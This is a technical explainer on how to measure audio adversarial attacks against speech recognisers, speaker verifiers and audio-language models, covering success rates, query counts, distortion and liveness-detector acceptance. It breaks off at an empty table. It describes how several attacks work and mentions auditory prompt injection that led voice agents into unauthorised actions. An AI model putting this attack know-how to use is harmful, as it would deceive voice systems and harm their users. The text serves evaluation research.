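# Measuring audio adversarial attacks: success rate, queries per example, L2 distortion and false-accept rate under liveness detection

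## What is attacked, and the four numbers used to judge an attack

An audio adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a recording, or to the sound in a room, that makes a speech or speaker recognition system give a wrong output. Speech recognition turns speech into text, and speaker recognition identifies who is speaking. The change is usually small, so a listener still hears the original words, perhaps with some noise. Playing a fake command out loud might also work, but anyone nearby would notice. When the attacker cannot see inside the target system, studies tend to report four numbers, which *PhantomSound* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists as the success rate, the number of queries per attack, the size of the added sound, and the rate at which a detector of loudspeaker speech accepts the attack.

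### Speech recognisers and speaker verifiers

*SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, describes a speech recogniser as working in roughly the following steps. A microphone turns sound into a list of numbers called samples. The system picks out the stretches that contain speech and filters out the high frequencies. It cuts the remaining audio into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds and reduces each frame to a few features, which are numbers that describe which frequencies are strong, weighted more or less as the ear weights them. A neural network then gives a probability for every character in every frame. Finally, a decoder turns the frame-by-frame characters into words, for example turning "llo-ockk" into "lock".

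A speaker verifier has most of the same components but no decoder. *Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how one works. A network F converts an utterance into a vector that represents the speaker's voice and ignores the words as far as possible. At enrolment the user speaks and the system stores the resulting vector t. When someone later claims to be that user and speaks an utterance v′, the system computes F(v′) and accepts the claim if its distance from t is below a threshold τ. Lowering τ keeps out more strangers but also rejects more genuine users, such as those with a cold or a bad microphone. A speaker identification system compares the voice with those of many enrolled people instead of one.

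Both kinds of system are in wide use. Developers can rent cloud services that transcribe the audio they upload. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM have sold such services for years, and *DUAP* (2026), a study of attacks on voice control, cites one from Tencent. Voice assistants reach far more people. *Google Gemini Vs. Alexa Plus* (Roepel, 2026) names Google's Gemini and Amazon's Alexa+ as the two market leaders in the home, and Amazon says people have bought over 600 million Alexa devices worldwide. Alexa+ runs on large language models and can order food, book a ride or arrange a home repair, according to Amazon (2026), so a misheard command can now cost money. For voice login, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards institute's rules for authentication, forbid voice comparison but allow fingerprints, irises and faces under certain conditions.

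The newest targets are language models that take speech as input without a separate transcription step. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, attacked 13 of them and also got commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure to take actions the user had not authorised. They treat this as a different problem from older attacks. The attacker controls only part of the input (a meeting recording, say, but not the user's question about it) and aims for a behaviour, such as sending an email, rather than a transcript. Success therefore needs a new definition before anyone can compare success rates from that work with those in the older literature.

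### Adversarial examples

Write the original recording, the carrier, as a vector x with one entry per sample. At 16,000 samples a second, one second of speech is a vector of 16,000 numbers. The perturbation δ is a second vector of the same length, and the adversarial example is the sum x + δ. If f is the recogniser and y the correct output for x, an untargeted attack needs only

f(x + δ) ≠ y,

and a targeted attack needs

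f(x + δ) = y_t, where y_t ≠ y and the attacker has chosen y_t in advance.

In both cases the attacker also tries to keep δ small, which papers usually express as a limit ε on its norm, ‖δ‖ < ε.

Abdullah and colleagues give the example of a recording of the word "lock". An untargeted attack succeeds if the system transcribes it as anything else, while a targeted attack might require "open". They add that "clock" would probably be an easier target than "open", so a single success rate for all of a paper's targeted attacks depends partly on which targets were chosen. The distinction is somewhat different in speaker recognition. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, call an attack targeted when it impersonates one particular user, and count almost any other induced failure as untargeted, including one that locks the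 real user out.

Some recent attacks do not fit the form x + δ. In *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026) steer a text-to-speech model, instead of altering a waveform, until it produces natural-sounding speech that recognisers get wrong. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) adds δ to the features of the recording, then rebuilds the sound with a vocoder, a program that turns features back into audio. One can still measure the difference between the original waveform and the result, but a vocoder rarely reproduces a waveform exactly, so there would be a difference even if δ were zero.

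### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can therefore compute the gradient. The gradient shows which way to change each sample of the recording to bring the output closer to the attacker's goal. Most attackers of a commercial system can only send an input and look at the answer, so their attack depends on how much information the answer contains. Each such exchange is called a query.

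With score access, the answer includes confidence scores. Abdullah and colleagues give the example of a recogniser that returns "lock" at 90%, "look" at 7% and "lokk" at 3%. An attacker can change the recording slightly, see 90% fall to 88%, and estimate the gradient from many such trials. With label-only access, the answer is just "lock" until a change to the recording produces a different transcript. Speech makes this harder still, because the service may return an empty transcript, which gives the attacker no hint about how to change the recording next. Guo and colleagues mixed the commands "stop" and "backward" and sent the result to Google's transcription service, which returned nothing. Google's image service, by contrast, had labelled a blend of a cat and a dog as a cat with 89% confidence.

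Hwang and colleagues point out that an attacker may have access to the similarity score even when the verifier shows its user only "accept" or "reject", because the server's reply, readable in the network traffic, can include the score.

An attacker without full access to the target can prepare examples on a surrogate, a model they control, and hope the examples also work on the target, a property known as transfer. Researchers have disagreed about how well this works. Abdullah and colleagues trained the same speech recogniser twice, with identical data, settings and random seeds, and found that examples made by gradient-based optimisation on one copy almost never worked on the other. Kamel and colleagues, writing about voice authentication, call transfer the main way black-box attacks succeed in practice. The two findings concern different systems, and since 2020 researchers have designed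 attacks on speech recognisers specifically to transfer. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists one, ZQ-Attack, that sends the target no queries. The older result from Abdullah and colleagues is best read as a warning that plain gradient attacks may not transfer.

"Black-box", the word most papers use for attacks on closed systems, has no settled meaning.

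| Work | What "black-box" means there |
|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | The attacker sees only the final label |
| Kamel and colleagues | The attacker sees only accept or reject |
| Hwang and colleagues | The attacker sees similarity scores |
| Abdullah and colleagues | The attacker knows the system's task and none of its components |
| *Beyond Waveform Robustness* | The attacker does not use the target at all while preparing examples |

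"Grey-box" is also used inconsistently. Guo and colleagues and Kamel and colleagues use it for attackers who can see the system's scores, whereas Abdullah and colleagues use it for attackers who know some of the system's components, whatever its answers contain. The same attack can therefore be classified differently in different papers. FakeBob, a 2021 attack on speaker recognition that uses scores, is grey-box in Guo and colleagues' comparison and black-box in Hwang and colleagues'. Abdullah and colleagues' survey lists Devil's Whisper, a 2020 attack on commercial assistants, as needing only labels, but one of Guo and colleagues' tables lists it as using confidence scores. Anyone who compares query counts for "black-box" attacks will end up comparing attackers who had very different information, so it is safer to check what each query returned than to rely on the label.

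### From the file to the room

Researchers test an adversarial example in one of two main ways. In an over-the-line test, they send the audio file directly to the system, so every sample of the perturbation δ arrives intact. In an over-the-air test, they play the sound through a loudspeaker and record it with a microphone. The loudspeaker, room, background noise and microphone all alter the sound, and can easily mask or distort a small perturbation. Abdullah and colleagues therefore rank attacks that work over the air well above those that work only as files, and treat the distance the sound travels as a separate measure of strength. A success rate is hard to interpret unless the test method is reported with it.

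Over-the-air attacks also face liveness detectors, which classify speech as coming from a live person or from a loudspeaker or synthesiser, whatever its transcript. The need for them became clear in the 1990s when, according to Kamel and colleagues, researchers got past early speaker verifiers by replaying a recording of the right person, whose voice matched. CITeR (2025), a biometrics research centre, distinguishes between checking whether a sample matches the stored reference and checking whether it comes from a live person. Voice assistants have the same weakness even when they don't check who is speaking, because they can accept commands played through a loudspeaker. *Void* (Ahmed, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) presents a detector designed with voice assistants in mind. CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind part of the work, explains that the detector compares the frequencies in a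 command with those typical of live voices and of loudspeakers.

### PhantomSound as the running example

PhantomSound, an attack by Guo and colleagues, uses the victim's own live speech as the carrier. The attacker first records the user giving a command, then mixes in short speech-like sounds, each between 50 and 300 milliseconds long, and sends the mixtures to the commercial transcription service that corresponds to the user's assistant. Guided only by the returned transcripts, the program keeps the sounds that push the transcript in the wanted direction, then makes them quieter for as long as the transcript still contains the intended error. When the user next speaks the command, a hidden loudspeaker plays only the perturbation δ, so the microphone receives it together with the live voice, and "turn right" may be transcribed as "turn left". Guo and colleagues tried this on four transcription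 services and five voice-controlled systems (one of them a stand-in, because IBM sells no assistant), and also tested a simpler variant in which the loudspeaker plays the complete adversarial example. They report about 300 queries for an untargeted example and about 1,500 for a targeted one. The queries go to the cloud service and not to the user's device, so the attack also depends on the two giving similar transcripts. Siri was excluded because Apple offered no such service to query. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that background noise disturbs the attack, that it works only at short range and cannot change much of a long sentence, and that for some pairs of command and target it finds no working perturbation.

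### The four numbers

The metrics on Guo and colleagues' list each go with a practical question:

1. Success rate, the successful attacks divided by the attempts: does it work?
2. Average queries per command, the total queries divided by the number of examples they produced: what does it cost?
3. L2 distortion, the size of δ computed from its squared samples: will people hear it?
4. False-accept rate, the share of attack recordings that a liveness detector accepts as live speech: will a defence stop it?

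The first three have counterparts in nearly all work on adversarial examples. Wen and colleagues, for instance, require an attack to be successful, imperceptible and efficient. The false-accept rate is more specific to sound played through a loudspeaker. The term can be confusing because in biometrics a "false accept" often means that a speaker verifier has mistaken a stranger for the enrolled user, an error NIST calls a false match. In *PhantomSound* the rate measures only the liveness detector's errors. A recording can pass as live without producing the transcript the attacker wants, and vice versa.

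The four numbers also depend on one another. PhantomSound uses many of its queries to make δ quieter, and Guo and colleagues note that an attacker who doesn't mind a louder sound can stop early. Whether 300 queries is few or many depends on how loud the result was and what counted as a success.

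## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

Researchers choose what goes into both the numerator and the denominator of a success rate. They decide what the recogniser must output, whether to count plays, examples or commands, how many tries each one gets, which attempts to exclude, and whether the sound has to cross a room. Any of these choices can change the rate by tens of percentage points, even if the attack stays the same.

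### The required output

Guo and colleagues use the loosest criterion for untargeted attacks, counting any change to the transcript as a success. IBM's service transcribed one example of "right" as "left", Amazon's returned "wrong" and Microsoft's returned "no", and any of these errors could reverse what the user meant. But Google's and Amazon's services also returned "write", which sounds the same, and three of the four services turned "yes" into "yeah". All of these count equally as successes, although Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the false transcripts are harmless.

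Homophones cause a further problem. A recogniser given one word with no context might return "write" for the unaltered recording too, at least sometimes. A tester can rule this out by running the unaltered recording through the recogniser first, preferably more than once.

*Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) argues that untargeted attacks on speech recognition are usually uninteresting, because making a system write "test sentense" for "test sentence" does little to help an attacker. Carlini and Wagner therefore count an attack as successful only if the transcript matches the target exactly, with no misspellings or extra characters. They took 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of read speech, and chose ten incorrect target sentences for each. With white-box access to DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser, they produced the exact target in every case.

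Even an exact-match criterion needs detailed rules. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) ignores capitalisation but treats any wrong word as a failure. The result also depends on the recogniser's settings. Carlini and Wagner made a quieter version of their examples for DeepSpeech's greedy decoder, which takes the likeliest character in each frame. With a beam-search decoder, which weighs many possible sentences, the transcripts of the same files often came closer to the target than to the original words but did not match it, so the files no longer counted as successes.

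### Edit distance and error rates

Researchers who want to give credit for near misses usually measure closeness by edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. For example, "lock" is one edit from "clock" and four from "open".

Word error rate applies the same idea to whole words:

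WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words in the shortest set of edits, and N is the number of words in the reference text. Character error rate counts characters instead, which suits languages such as Chinese that don't put spaces between words.

An attacker wants a high word error rate in an untargeted attack, where the reference is the correct transcript, and a low one in a targeted attack, where the reference is the target transcript. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors. If the reference is "play music" and the system writes "please play some more music", it has inserted three words against a two-word reference, so the rate is 150%.

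Neither word error rate nor character error rate tracks meaning very well. Suppose the target is "open the door", which has 13 characters including spaces. The output "open a door" has a word error rate of 33% and a character error rate of 23% (three edits). "Open the floor" has the same word error rate and a lower character error rate, 15%, but is much less likely to trigger the intended command.

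In *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018) report both exact matches and similarity to the target. They attacked DeepSpeech with 100 Common Voice recordings, using only the model's output scores. Each target was two words drawn at random from the 1,000 most common English words. Within 3,000 rounds of search, 35% of the recordings produced the exact target, and 22% did so within 1,000 rounds. Outputs were on average 89.25% similar to their targets. Taori and colleagues suggest that a highly similar output can still count as a success, since both people and recognisers tolerate typos.

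Part of the gap between 35% and 89.25% comes from the formula:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance from output to target) / (length of the original transcript)

The similarity score divides the edit distance by the length of the system's original transcript, which may be much longer than a two-word target. If the original transcript has 40 characters, the target has nine, and the attacked system returns an empty transcript, the edit distance to the target is nine and the similarity is 1 − 9/40, or 77.5%. Dividing by the length of the target would give 0%.

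The average edit distance, 2.3, is easier to interpret. Since 35% of the recordings had a distance of zero, the other 65% must have averaged about 3.5 edits, on targets of only two words. Two edits are enough to turn "on" into "off". For an attacker who wants a device to obey a command, the relevant figure is the 35% that matched exactly, while the similarity mostly shows that the search was getting closer to the target. Taori and colleagues think more rounds could have produced more exact matches, though the altered recordings would have been less like the originals.

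### Plays, examples and commands

An attacker may prepare several adversarial examples for one command and play each of them several times. The success rate can therefore be calculated over commands, examples or plays, and published rates don't all use the same one.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) measures success per example. It presents two attacks: Occam, which queries cloud services with label-only access, and NI-Occam, which plays sounds to voice assistants without querying them beforehand. For NI-Occam, it tests one example for each of ten commands, such as "turn off the light", and counts an example as successful if the assistant recognises the command within three plays. Between four and six of the ten examples succeeded on each of five assistants, for an average success rate of 52%.

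Fang and colleagues count ZQ-Attack as successful on a command if at least one of its examples for that command works. In the over-the-air test, they made ten examples per command and played each up to three times, so the attack had up to 30 chances per command. It succeeded on all ten commands with both Siri and Alexa. On average, 6.6 of the ten examples for a command worked. Counting examples instead, as Zheng and colleagues do, would have given a success rate of 66%.

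The effect of retries is easy to calculate when the tries are independent. If each succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts are independent, an attack that works on 40% of plays will work at least once in three plays 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). If each candidate example has a 20% chance of working, five candidates give a 67% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.8⁵). With 30 plays, even a 10% chance per play gives a 96% chance of at least one success.

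Real plays are not independent, however. Zheng and colleagues tested NI-Occam with up to 30 plays and found that the success rate stopped rising after 17, at 70%. If the plays had been independent, an attack that succeeded 60% of the time within three plays would have succeeded more than 99% of the time within 17. Most likely, some examples have a fair chance on every play and others have almost none, so repeating the latter barely helps. Candidates for the same command probably also tend to fail together, since they share a target and often a carrier. The formula is therefore a poor way to convert one paper's rate into another's, and a careful comparison needs the result of each play.

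Whether it is reasonable to take the best of several examples depends on when the attacker learns which one works. Someone who can query the target can test the examples in private and play only one that works. An attacker using ZQ-Attack sends no queries, so they have to play the examples at the victim's device one after another until one works, and someone may notice.

The difference is largest in Fang and colleagues' tests on 16 open-source recognisers. ZQ-Attack's success rate was 100% on every recogniser when counted by command, but averaged 65% when counted by example. The per-example rate was 16% on a medium-sized version of the Citrinet recogniser. Fewer than 3% of the examples for the command "send a text" worked on that model, but the command still counted as a success.

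### Attacks that succeed by construction

Some attacks have a 100% success rate because of where they start. Occam begins with a synthesised recording of the target command, which the recogniser already transcribes as the target. It then moves this recording step by step towards the carrier and keeps a change only if the transcript is still right. In the notation used earlier, it looks for the δ that minimises

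L(δ) = ‖δ‖ if f(x + δ) = y_t, and L(δ) = ∞ otherwise.

The attacker has a recording with the required transcript whenever the search stops, even if it stops before the first step. Before that step, the "adversarial example" is just a voice speaking the command and contains nothing of the carrier. The success rate therefore does not measure the quality of the attack without a limit on the size of δ.

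Zheng and colleagues ran six label-only attacks of this type against DeepSpeech, and all six had a 100% success rate. Their average signal-to-noise ratios ranged from −0.73 decibels, where the added sound has more energy than the carrier, to 12.65 decibels for Occam, where the carrier has about 18 times the energy of the added sound. If success also required a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 10 decibels, Occam's average would have passed and the other five, none above 5.41, would have failed.

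In the same test, two attacks with score access that begin at the carrier and search for the target succeeded in 10% and 63% of cases, with average signal-to-noise ratios above 18 decibels. When such an attack fails, the command never appears in the transcript, whereas a failed attack like Occam produces the command but anyone in the room can hear it. Ranking all eight attacks by success rate would put one whose added sound is louder than the carrier ahead of two that are far quieter. Zheng and colleagues warn that their success rates should be read alongside the signal-to-noise ratio.

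A fairer measure counts an attempt as successful only if it meets both conditions:

success rate at limit s = (attempts with f(x + δ) = y_t and SNR ≥ s) / (all attempts)

Testers can calculate this for several values of s from existing data, and the result will drop quickly as s rises if the attack merely starts from the answer.

ZQ-Attack also starts from a recording of the target command, mixed into a song at reduced volume, but its 100% success rate on commercial services is a real result. This starting point guarantees the right transcript only on the attacker's own surrogate models. The target system could have transcribed the sound differently, and often did for individual examples.

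### What goes in the denominator

Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *SOUNDBREAK*, attacked the sound track of videos to make language models answer questions about them wrongly. They define the success rate as the share of originally correct answers that the attack turned into wrong ones:

success rate = (answers that were right before the attack and wrong after it) / (answers that were right before the attack)

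This leaves out questions the model got wrong before the attack. On one benchmark, VideoLLaMA2 answered 95.6% of questions correctly before the strongest attack and 3.9% after it, which gives a success rate of 96%. The same rule would help with untargeted attacks on speech recognisers, because a tester would not count "write" as a success if the system had already mistakenly returned "write" for the clean recording.

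Other exclusions need more care. Carlini and Wagner chose only targets that were possible in principle, because DeepSpeech can output at most 50 characters per second of audio and no perturbation could fit a longer sentence into the recording. This seems reasonable. Guo and colleagues made a more consequential choice for their over-the-air tests, in which they played only examples that had already worked over the line. Their rates therefore answer a conditional question: if an example works as a file, how often does it work through a loudspeaker? For the chance that an attacker starting from scratch will succeed, one has to multiply:

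P(works over the air) = P(works as a file) × P(works over the air, given that it works as a file)

Restricting a loudspeaker test to examples that work as files assumes that the others would also fail over the air. Guo and colleagues report a targeted success rate of 68% in one comparison without a loudspeaker, and about 80% for complete adversarial examples in their loudspeaker test. If both figures applied to the same commands, the combined rate would be about 54%. Leaving out the failures can matter a lot for particular commands. Guo and colleagues found no way to turn "call mom" into "call 911" on Google's or IBM's service, and a test restricted to working examples would not count that failure.

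### Files, loudspeakers and devices

Guo and colleagues tested PhantomSound over the air in two settings. In the first, they played sounds through a loudspeaker 50 centimetres from an iPhone, recorded them and sent the recordings to the transcription services. They played each of five examples five times and averaged the results, so their success rate is per play, which is a stricter measure than Zheng and colleagues' three tries. In the second, they played the sounds to voice-controlled devices.

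| What the loudspeaker plays | Goal | Recorded by a phone, then sent to the service | Played to a device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete adversarial example | Untargeted | 100% | about 80% |
| Complete adversarial example | Targeted | 80% | about 50% |
| Perturbation only, while the user speaks | Untargeted | 81% | about 45% |
| Perturbation only, while the user speaks | Targeted | 72% | below 45% |

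These are averages over the services or devices. The targeted complete examples worked on 11 of 25 plays with Google Home and 16 of 25 with Amazon Echo. With so few plays, some of that difference could be chance. The drop between the last two columns probably comes partly from differences between the devices and the cloud services on which Guo and colleagues tuned the examples.

The rates are lower for the perturbation alone because the attacker has to fit a prepared sound to speech that has not happened yet. PhantomSound is designed to tolerate timing errors of up to 400 milliseconds, but in tests its success rate fell steadily as the delay grew. Success also depends on the speaker. Guo and colleagues added four perturbations made for one man's voice to recordings of 100 other people. The transcript changed for 98% of the men and 74% of the women. It changed to the chosen target for a little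 over half of the men and fewer than 40% of the women.

Distance, loudness and direction also affect the success rate. Guo and colleagues played a perturbation designed to change "turn right" into "turn left", and it worked more often when the loudspeaker was closer or louder. They also played examples to two phones from 12 directions, 30 degrees apart. The attack worked best from directly in front of or behind the phones, and worse from the side.

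An over-the-air success rate therefore applies only to the arrangement of loudspeaker, microphone and room in which it was measured. Fang and colleagues put their loudspeaker about 10 centimetres from the device in a quiet office, and Zheng and colleagues used about 15 centimetres. In open space, sound from a small source loses about 14 decibels between 10 and 50 centimetres, so at the same volume ZQ-Attack, played from 10 centimetres, had a considerable advantage over PhantomSound, played from 50.

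Playing and re-recording speech can cause transcription errors without any attack, so an untargeted test needs clean speech as a control. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* played clean and adversarial versions of 100 spoken sentences through a loudspeaker, re-recorded them on smartphones and transcribed the recordings. The word error rate was 7.45% for the clean versions and 78.23% for the adversarial ones, so the equipment and the room can explain only a small part of the errors.

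The date of a test is also worth recording. When Fang and colleagues tried KENKU, an attack published in 2023, it succeeded on all ten commands against Microsoft's service and on none against Alibaba's. They suspect that Alibaba had updated its recogniser in the meantime.

### Acceptance thresholds in speaker verification

A speaker verifier accepts or rejects a recording instead of transcribing it, so an impersonation attack succeeds if the verifier accepts the recording. The verifier accepts recordings whose distance from the victim's stored vector is below a threshold τ, so the success rate depends on τ as well as on the attack. Suppose an attacker has five recordings at distances of 0.30, 0.38, 0.44, 0.47 and 0.60. The success rate is 80% with τ = 0.5, because the verifier accepts four of them, but 40% with τ = 0.4, because it accepts only two.

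A lower threshold has the opposite effect on attacks meant to lock the real user out, because it makes the user's own voice easier to push past the threshold.

A success rate against a verifier is hard to interpret without knowing how often the verifier, at the same threshold, accepts a stranger's unaltered voice and how often it rejects the genuine user. If it accepts 10% of strangers, some of the attacks would have succeeded without any perturbation. Testers of commercial systems often can't see or change the threshold. Zheng and colleagues attacked a verifier from the Chinese company Jingdong that returned only "accept" or "reject", so their result applies only to the threshold the company was using at the time. Their attack, Occam, also had a 100% success rate there by construction, because its search starts from a recording of the victim.

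Text-dependent verifiers require the user to speak a fixed sentence, so an attack recording has to match the expected words as well as the voice. A success rate measured on a verifier that accepts any words doesn't apply to them.

### Language models that take speech as input

A language model can give many acceptable answers to a spoken question, so an exact match is rarely a sensible test, and recent work uses several substitutes.

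Researchers can score an attack by how much it raises the word error rate, a measure they also use for ordinary speech recognisers. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* does this and sets no threshold for success. Its attack raised the average word error rate of the small version of Whisper, OpenAI's open-source recogniser, from 4.75% to 75.43%. An average of about 75% could mean that the system got every word wrong in three quarters of the recordings and none wrong in the rest, or that it got three quarters of the words wrong in every recording. If a single wrong word counts as success, the success rate would be 75% in the first case and 100% in the second.

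The average also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. An empty transcript has a word error rate of exactly 100%, because every word is a deletion, and so does a transcript of the right length with every word wrong. An earlier attack in the same comparison, Muting Whisper, reached 99.52%, but it is designed to make the recogniser write nothing, so it would be useless to someone who wanted the system to write something else.

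The other common substitute is a judge, a second language model that labels answers as correct or incorrect. Hussain and colleagues used a different score for each kind of task: the share of correct answers that became incorrect for multiple-choice questions, word error rate for Whisper, and a judge for AVSD, a benchmark with free-text answers about videos. On AVSD, an attack succeeded if the judge's label changed from "correct" to "incorrect".

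Seven versions of the attack on VideoLLaMA2 had success rates from 10% to 96% on the multiple-choice questions, but only from 42% to 59% on AVSD, where a judge scores free-text answers. The version that succeeded 10% of the time on multiple-choice questions succeeded 50% of the time on AVSD. Free-text answers may simply be easier to disturb, or the judge may change its verdict when the model merely rephrases its answer, in which case much of the 50% has little to do with the attack. A tester could find out by adding harmless background noise to the same videos and counting how often the verdict changes.

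Word error rate needs the same control, because a large rise may show only that the added sound was loud. Hussain and colleagues found that Whisper's errors depended mainly on how much the attack distorted the sound, and much less on which part of the model it targeted.

A 50% success rate under a judge, a 50-point rise in word error rate and a 50% rate of exact matches measure different things, and no formula converts one into another. Attacks on voice agents need another test, which checks whether the agent took the unauthorised action. Researchers who keep the recordings and the systems' full outputs can still rescore them later under someone else's criterion.

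### One set of outcomes, four success rates

The following results are invented. A tester has a recording of the sentence "it may rain today", which the recogniser transcribes correctly, and uses it as the carrier for five target commands. The tester makes two adversarial examples, A and B, for each command and plays each example twice, for 20 plays in total. A dash means the recogniser returned the original sentence.

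| Target | A, play 1 | A, play 2 | B, play 1 | B, play 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open the door | open the door | open a door | open the floor | – |
| play some music | play some music | play some music | play sad music | – |
| call my wife | call my life | – | call my wife | call my life |
| send a text | send a text | send text | send a test | – |
| dim the lights | in the lights | – | – | it made rain today |

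| Criterion | Unit | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to the original transcript | Play | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| At most one word wrong, compared with the target | Play | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Exact match with the target | Play | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| Exact match at least once in four plays | Command | 4 of 5 | 80% |

The highest success rate comes from a criterion that requires an exact match, because each command was allowed four plays to produce one. When an exact match is required on a single play, the attack fails three-quarters of the time.

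## Counting queries and turning them into money, time and exposure

A query count is a proxy for money, time and exposure, because the attacker pays for each recording, waits for each answer, and may attract the provider's attention. An attack that does well on one of these measures can do badly on another. Published counts are also hard to compare because researchers count different things.

### What a query count includes

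Guo and colleagues divide the total number of queries by the number of adversarial examples produced. For untargeted attacks, they report 148 examples from about 44,000 queries, an average of 301 each. Dividing 44,000 by 148 gives 297, and the difference is probably due to rounding. The average ranged from 215 queries on Amazon's service to 345 on Google's. Amazon's service always returned some transcript, while Google's was the most likely to return nothing when the audio was unclear, which still uses up a query.

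The average number of queries per success should include queries from failed searches, which raise it, but Guo and colleagues leave these out of their targeted results. They tried four pairs of command and target on four services and found examples for 14 of the 16 combinations. Their figure of about 1,500 queries matches the mean of the four services' averages, which omit the two failures ("call mom" to "call 911" on Google's and IBM's services). Averaging the 14 successes directly gives 1,463. If each failed search had used 3,000 queries, the average would be 1,891 queries per success.

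The mean number of queries is better for predicting the bill for many examples, and the median is better for describing a typical search. If five searches take 200, 250, 300, 350 and 4,000 queries, the mean is 1,020 and the median is 300. The median can also include failures, provided that more than half of the searches succeed, because a failure ranks as longer than any success. Guo and colleagues list the cost of one brute-force attack as infinite because the recogniser kept returning empty transcripts and the search made no progress. Including a single run like that would make the mean infinite.

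Some published query counts are budgets. *When Evil Calls* (Liu, Yu and colleagues) presents TAINT, a label-only attack that reaches speech recognisers through video calls. TAINT searches until it has used its whole budget, 1,500 queries in the paper's comparison, and then returns the quietest version it found. Occam's 30,000 queries are also a budget. Both searches start from audio that already produces the target command, so "queries until success" means little unless success includes a limit on loudness.

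For attacks that use a surrogate model, the query count depends on whether it includes the queries used to train the surrogate. Devil's Whisper, a 2020 attack on commercial assistants, uses about 1,500 queries to build a surrogate for ten commands, or 150 per command. Guo and colleagues report that the attacker then needs about 100 more per command to test candidate examples. The total is about 250 queries per command, although comparison tables usually list the attack at 1,500.

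Three attacks therefore have the same published count for different reasons:

| Attack | Published count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| PhantomSound, targeted | about 1,500 | Average search, leaving out failures |
| TAINT | 1,500 | Full budget for one example |
| Devil's Whisper | about 1,500 | Training one surrogate for ten commands |

White-box attacks appear in the same tables, but their "queries" are steps of a calculation on a model the attacker already has, so no provider sees them or charges for them. The counts can also differ between papers. Zheng and colleagues list about 100 queries for CommanderSong, a white-box attack that hides commands in music, while Liu and colleagues list 1,000.

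Query counts are easier to compare when the attacks end at the same L2 distortion. Guo and colleagues ran several attacks at the same distortion on two versions of DeepSpeech, using the same ten commands. PhantomSound needed 185 and 226 queries on average for the two versions, respectively, while an attack with score access needed 206 and 197, and a white-box attack needed 90 and 75. PhantomSound used about as many queries as the score-based attack, with less information.

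Making a perturbation more robust also takes more queries. To make one tolerate timing errors, Guo and colleagues test it at four different delays, which quadruples the queries for each gradient estimate. Query counts for examples that work only as files are therefore not comparable with counts for examples that must tolerate timing errors.

### Charging for failed runs

An attacker who wants one working example has to pay for the failures along the way. If a share p of runs succeed, there are (1 − p)/p failures for every success, so

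queries per success = q_s + ((1 − p) / p) × q_f

where q_s is the average number of queries in a successful run and q_f the average in a failed one.

PhantomSound's 68% success rate for targeted attacks means an average of 0.47 failed runs per success. If the attacker gives up on a run after an assumed cap of 3,000 queries, each success takes 1,500 + 0.47 × 3,000, or about 2,900 queries, nearly twice the published 1,500. With a cap of 2,000 the total would be about 2,400, and with 5,000 about 3,900.

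A curve of success against queries avoids having to choose one cap. For each number of queries q, it shows

S(q) = (runs that succeeded within q queries) / (all runs)

Failed runs stay in the denominator, so they lower the success rate. The curve crosses 50% at the median query count and flattens where more queries no longer raise the success rate.

Two attacks with the same mean query count can have different success rates under the same query limit. Suppose one attack always takes 1,000 queries, and another takes 100 queries half the time and 1,900 the other half. Both have a mean of 1,000, but with a limit of 500 queries, the first never succeeds and the second succeeds half the time.

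Taori and colleagues' attack on DeepSpeech gives two points on a real curve. It produced the exact target for 22% of recordings within 1,000 rounds of search and for 35% within 3,000. Zheng and colleagues put the attack at about 300,000 queries, or roughly 100 per round, so S(100,000) is about 22% and S(300,000) is about 35%.

Those two points are enough to estimate the number of queries per success, assuming that each run stops when it succeeds. With a cap of 100,000 queries, 78 of every 100 runs fail and use 7.8 million queries between them. The 22 successes use at most another 2.2 million, so each success takes about 350,000 to 450,000 queries. With a cap of 300,000, the same calculation gives about 590,000 to 730,000. An attacker with many recordings would do better to give up early and try another one, but an attacker who needs a particular recording would have to keep going.

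For attacks that start from the target command, the curve needs a fixed loudness limit, or it starts at 100% and stays there.

### The bill for PhantomSound and Devil's Whisper

Guo and colleagues also convert queries into dollars. Speech services charge by the length of the audio, so the cost depends on how long the queries are as well as how many there are. For Devil's Whisper, they assume that each of the 1,500 training queries lasts 25 seconds, which comes to 625 minutes, or 62.5 minutes for each of the ten commands. Testing candidates adds 10 minutes per command (100 recordings of 6 seconds each). The total is 72.5 minutes per command, which costs $1.74 at Google's price of $0.024 a minute.

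In this calculation, each PhantomSound query is one second long. A targeted example takes 25 minutes of audio and costs $0.60, and an untargeted one takes 5 minutes and costs $0.12. Guo and colleagues conclude that PhantomSound saves 65.5% on targeted examples and 93.1% on untargeted ones. The 93.1% figure comes from comparing an untargeted attack with a targeted one, so only the 65.5% figure is based on attacks of the same type.

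Even the 65.5% depends on dividing the training by ten. If n commands share the same surrogate, Devil's Whisper needs

minutes per command = 625/n + 10

| Commands sharing the surrogate | Minutes per command | Cost per command |
|---|---|---|
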